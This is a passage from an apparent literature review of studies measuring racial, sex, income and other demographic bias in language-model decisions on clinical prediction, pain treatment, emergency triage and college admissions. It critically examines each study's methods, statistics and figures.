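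*Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* argues that even a change prompted by race can be appropriate. Its models used messages from HIV patients to identify what might stop them from taking their medication. Adding racial and gender descriptors changed 19% of the answers from the best fine-tuned model and 18% of those from GPT-4.1. Of the fine-tuned model's changes, 65% were to "social situation", a category linked to stigma. These changes may reflect useful sensitivity to patients' lives, but the rest of the message was the same, so the model may also have assumed a problem that the patient never mentioned.

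### Hospital records

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with boosted decision trees on two tasks: predicting whether a patient in Nashville would leave hospital within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient in Boston would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The language models made predictions for 1,500 records from each hospital.

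They compared fairness by race, sex and age, using the parity gap and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. GPT-4 without examples was fairer than the trees in all 12 comparisons. With five similar patients in the prompt, it was fairer in 10.

However, GPT-4 was a poor predictor. Given one patient who went to intensive care and one who did not, the trees gave the first a higher risk 89% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 60% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. As with GPT-3.5 on German Credit, small gaps are therefore weak evidence of fairness. The significance tests are also too lenient, because they treat 30 resamples of the same patients as independent measurements. The published margins of error for GPT-4 are about five times narrower than 1,500 patients can support.

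Brown and colleagues also removed all demographic information. Sex and age can be legitimate inputs, but the trees predicted just as well without the demographic data, perhaps because other features provide much the same information. GPT-4 also did no worse when it was given no examples, but when it was given examples, its score on the intensive care task fell from 61% to 53%.

#### Missed deaths in intensive care

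*Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* gives the most detailed figures by group. Qwen3-32B used data from patients' first day in intensive care to predict whether they would die in hospital. The test set had 13,546 patients, of whom 1,965 died. The table shows the percentage of these deaths that the model failed to predict with each of four prompts. The last column follows from the paper's overall results.

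| Prompt | Men | Women | Aged 18–59 | Aged 60+ | White | Black | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30.6 | 22.3 | 14.3 | 32.3 | 25.1 | 19.3 | 27.5 |
| Told to ignore age, sex and ethnicity | 33.6 | 26.7 | 19.1 | 35.5 | 30.9 | 23.5 | 29.5 |
| Fairness plus step-by-step reasoning | 24.2 | 20.7 | 11.9 | 27.2 | 22.1 | 17.5 | 36.8 |
| With a similar past case | 25.9 | 25.6 | 17.0 | 29.6 | 25.3 | 24.8 | 15.0 |

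With the basic prompt, the model missed more deaths among men than among women and more among white patients than among Black patients. The largest gap was between age groups. The fairness instruction increased missed deaths in every group shown and widened the gap between white and Black patients.

The fourth prompt, the paper's own method, adds a similar patient whom the model had misjudged earlier, along with the correct outcome. The paper reports that this nearly eliminated the gaps by sex and between Black and white patients. But the racial gap closed because the model missed more deaths among Black patients than before, while the share it missed among white patients hardly changed.

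The figures for the last two prompts are also contradictory. The rate for all patients is an average of the rates for men and women, so it must lie between them, but it is higher than both for the reasoning prompt and lower than both for the past-case prompt. At least one set of results is wrong, so the claim that this method made the model both fairer and more accurate is unreliable.

The method also brings race into the decision. For a 57-year-old Asian man, the model lowered the predicted risk of death from 55% to 45%, citing a tendency to overestimate risk for non-white patients. The paper compares the model with boosted trees only on predictive performance, so it doesn't show which was fairer.

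#### Newer models

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. It reports that leading language models not trained on the task were generally fairer than many conventional models, which sometimes amplified biases by age and sex. Fine-tuning occasionally made language models less fair. The newer language models predicted much better than Brown and colleagues' GPT-4. When predicting deaths in the Boston data, GPT-4o with examples in the prompt ranked pairs of patients correctly 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the best fully trained model.

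The test's weakness is its small size. The Boston test set had 200 patients, 17 of whom died. If about half of those 17 were women, missing one of their deaths would shift the women's true positive rate by more than 10 points.

*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), whose tasks include predicting type 2 diabetes, reports parity gaps that vary widely between datasets. In one set of records, a small fine-tuned Llama had a gap of 2 points against Hispanic patients, compared with 12 for a graph neural network. In the Boston data, the gap against Asian patients was 31 points for the Llama and 34 for the graph neural network.

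### Steering a model away from race

Anderson and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of race by changing the internal calculations of TabPFN, which is a tabular foundation model, not a language model. Their medical dataset covers 1,686 young children who might have a urinary tract infection. Collecting urine from children this young is difficult, so doctors use the estimated risk of infection to decide whether to insert a catheter.

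The dataset has seven yes-or-no features, including age and sex. The sex feature puts circumcised boys in one category and girls and uncircumcised boys in the other. Anderson and colleagues left age and sex available to the model and targeted only race.

They steered the model by shifting its internal representation at one layer, much as Tripathy and Buckmann did with mortgage applications, but to weaken the effect of race. They found the direction of the shift by comparing each record with an altered version, in which either only the race had changed or Llama 3 had also rewritten related features. The table shows how steering changed the effect of race on predicted probabilities, and how it changed accuracy, in percentage points.

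| Source of the steering direction | Race effect, infections | Accuracy, infections | Race effect, COMPAS | Accuracy, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, only race changed | −15.4 | −5.5 | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Infections, rewritten records | −2.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, only race changed | −12.5 | −1.0 | +16.5 | −2.5 |
| COMPAS, rewritten records | −8.8 | 0 | −4.6 | −0.6 |

A direction learned from defendants also worked on children, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents race similarly in both tasks. The evidence for this is limited, because disabling the layer they steered removed only 1.6% of the race effect. In the second row, accuracy on infections stayed the same because no child's yes-or-no prediction changed. Before steering, true and false positive rates for Black children differed from those for other children by up to 17 points, and the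 study does not report whether that gap narrowed.

### Pain treatment in written cases

Tests on written cases are more common, but the researcher invents or adapts the patient, so there is usually no real outcome to compare with the model's answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested models from families including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Doctors have long undertreated pain in racial minorities. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores.

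In the first of two experiments, four open models were given six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone. Each case appeared in versions for four races and two sexes, which the prompt either stated or suggested through a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. To measure the noise floor, or how much the answers vary by chance, Young and Matthews repeated each prompt with a different seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The table shows how often, in percent, the decision about a strong opioid changed when the prompt stated race and sex.

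| Model | Same patient, new seed (noise floor) | Different race or sex, same seed | Different race or sex, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9 | 5.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1 | 7.6 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The last column is comparable with the floor, but the middle column is not, because sharing a seed removes much of the noise. The last column exceeds the floor by less than 2 points for every model. A small excess does not rule out bias, so the researchers also compared average treatment between groups and found no significant differences.

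For these six cases alone, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 4 to 14 percentage points in strong opioids and at most 0.17 points in pain ratings. After allowing for the choice of cases, they could not rule out opioid gaps of about 20 percentage points, so they could have missed a gap as large as the one between men and women in the emergency department.

The second experiment added 50 cases written by a clinician and tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning switched on. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were reliably smaller than 10 points, which is much stronger evidence against a large gap.

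Six differences remained under a less strict correction within each model, and all of them favoured Black patients, with higher pain ratings or more opioids. The largest opioid difference came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning, which offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models, although the clinician's reference answer was always the low dose.

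Such a test can easily mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two models copied it every time, which would have hidden any bias. Later, Gemma seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's, but nearly all of that difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker.

### Emergency patients with different backgrounds

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects with a wider range of social labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases, and nine other models judged each case without a label and with each of 23 labels covering gender, race, income, housing and sexual orientation. The models decided how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

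The effect on urgency was tiny, and it was significant in only two of the nine models. All nine showed a large effect on mental health assessments. GPT-4o, for example, was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for homeless patients than for patients with no label.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the final study, published in *Nature Medicine*, used 1,000 cases and produced more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

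The study had no neutral label, such as a hobby, for comparison. But sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain effects this large, or the difference between rich and poor patients, since both groups were labeled.

Some of the changes may still be reasonable. Admitting a homeless patient can make sense if they have nowhere to recover. Giving someone with chest pain a mental health assessment because their record lists them as bisexual is much harder to justify.

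### College applicants

In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) created 30,000 college applicants to match known patterns in US data, such as the tendency of richer applicants to have higher test scores and more activities. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then played an admissions officer at 60 real colleges.

Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone when it had to answer without giving reasons. The other three models favoured applicants who were poor or the first in their family to attend college. Eligibility for a fee waiver, which depends on low income, multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9 to 5.9, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 for moving up one fifth in academic performance. The real preference for poorer applicants may be slightly stronger, because they probably had somewhat weaker records within each fifth.

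Nghiem and colleagues then asked the models for a short justification with each decision. They state in their abstract that this amplified the preference for poorer applicants, but in their regression the effects of fee waivers and first-generation status generally became smaller. The explanations often cited hardship, and the models reversed more rejections for poorer applicants. The regression is the better guide to the overall preference because it counts reversals in both directions. Some reversals may also be due to instability, since the study has no baseline for how often decisions change by chance.

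A college may have good reason to consider hardship, just as a doctor may have good reason to consider a patient's sex. Nghiem and colleagues object mainly that the models did so too rigidly, rejecting strong applicants because they had not faced hardship.

### Which groups do the models favour?

In these two fields, the models do not consistently disadvantage the groups that people have treated worse. The few significant differences in pain treatment favoured Black patients, and the admissions models favoured poor applicants, whereas real colleges often favour rich ones. But two other results follow the historical pattern. Models favoured high-income patients for scans, and *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

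Part of the difference may come from whether models are asked to predict or to recommend. *DeVisE* (2025) changed the race or gender in hospital records and asked models to predict the length of stay. Where the changes had a significant effect, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white and Asian patients, in line with known disparities in care. A model can predict such disparities and still recommend equal treatment, as Bhargava and colleagues found with invented candidates.

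In medicine, it can also be unclear which answer is favourable. An extra opioid prescription relieves pain but carries a risk of addiction, and an unnecessary mental health assessment can delay the right diagnosis.

The results also depend on how a record shows disadvantage. The admissions models strongly favoured applicants with a fee waiver, but slightly favoured those from richer postcodes and private schools. A poor applicant whose record shows disadvantage only through a poorer postcode and a public school would therefore be at a small disadvantage.
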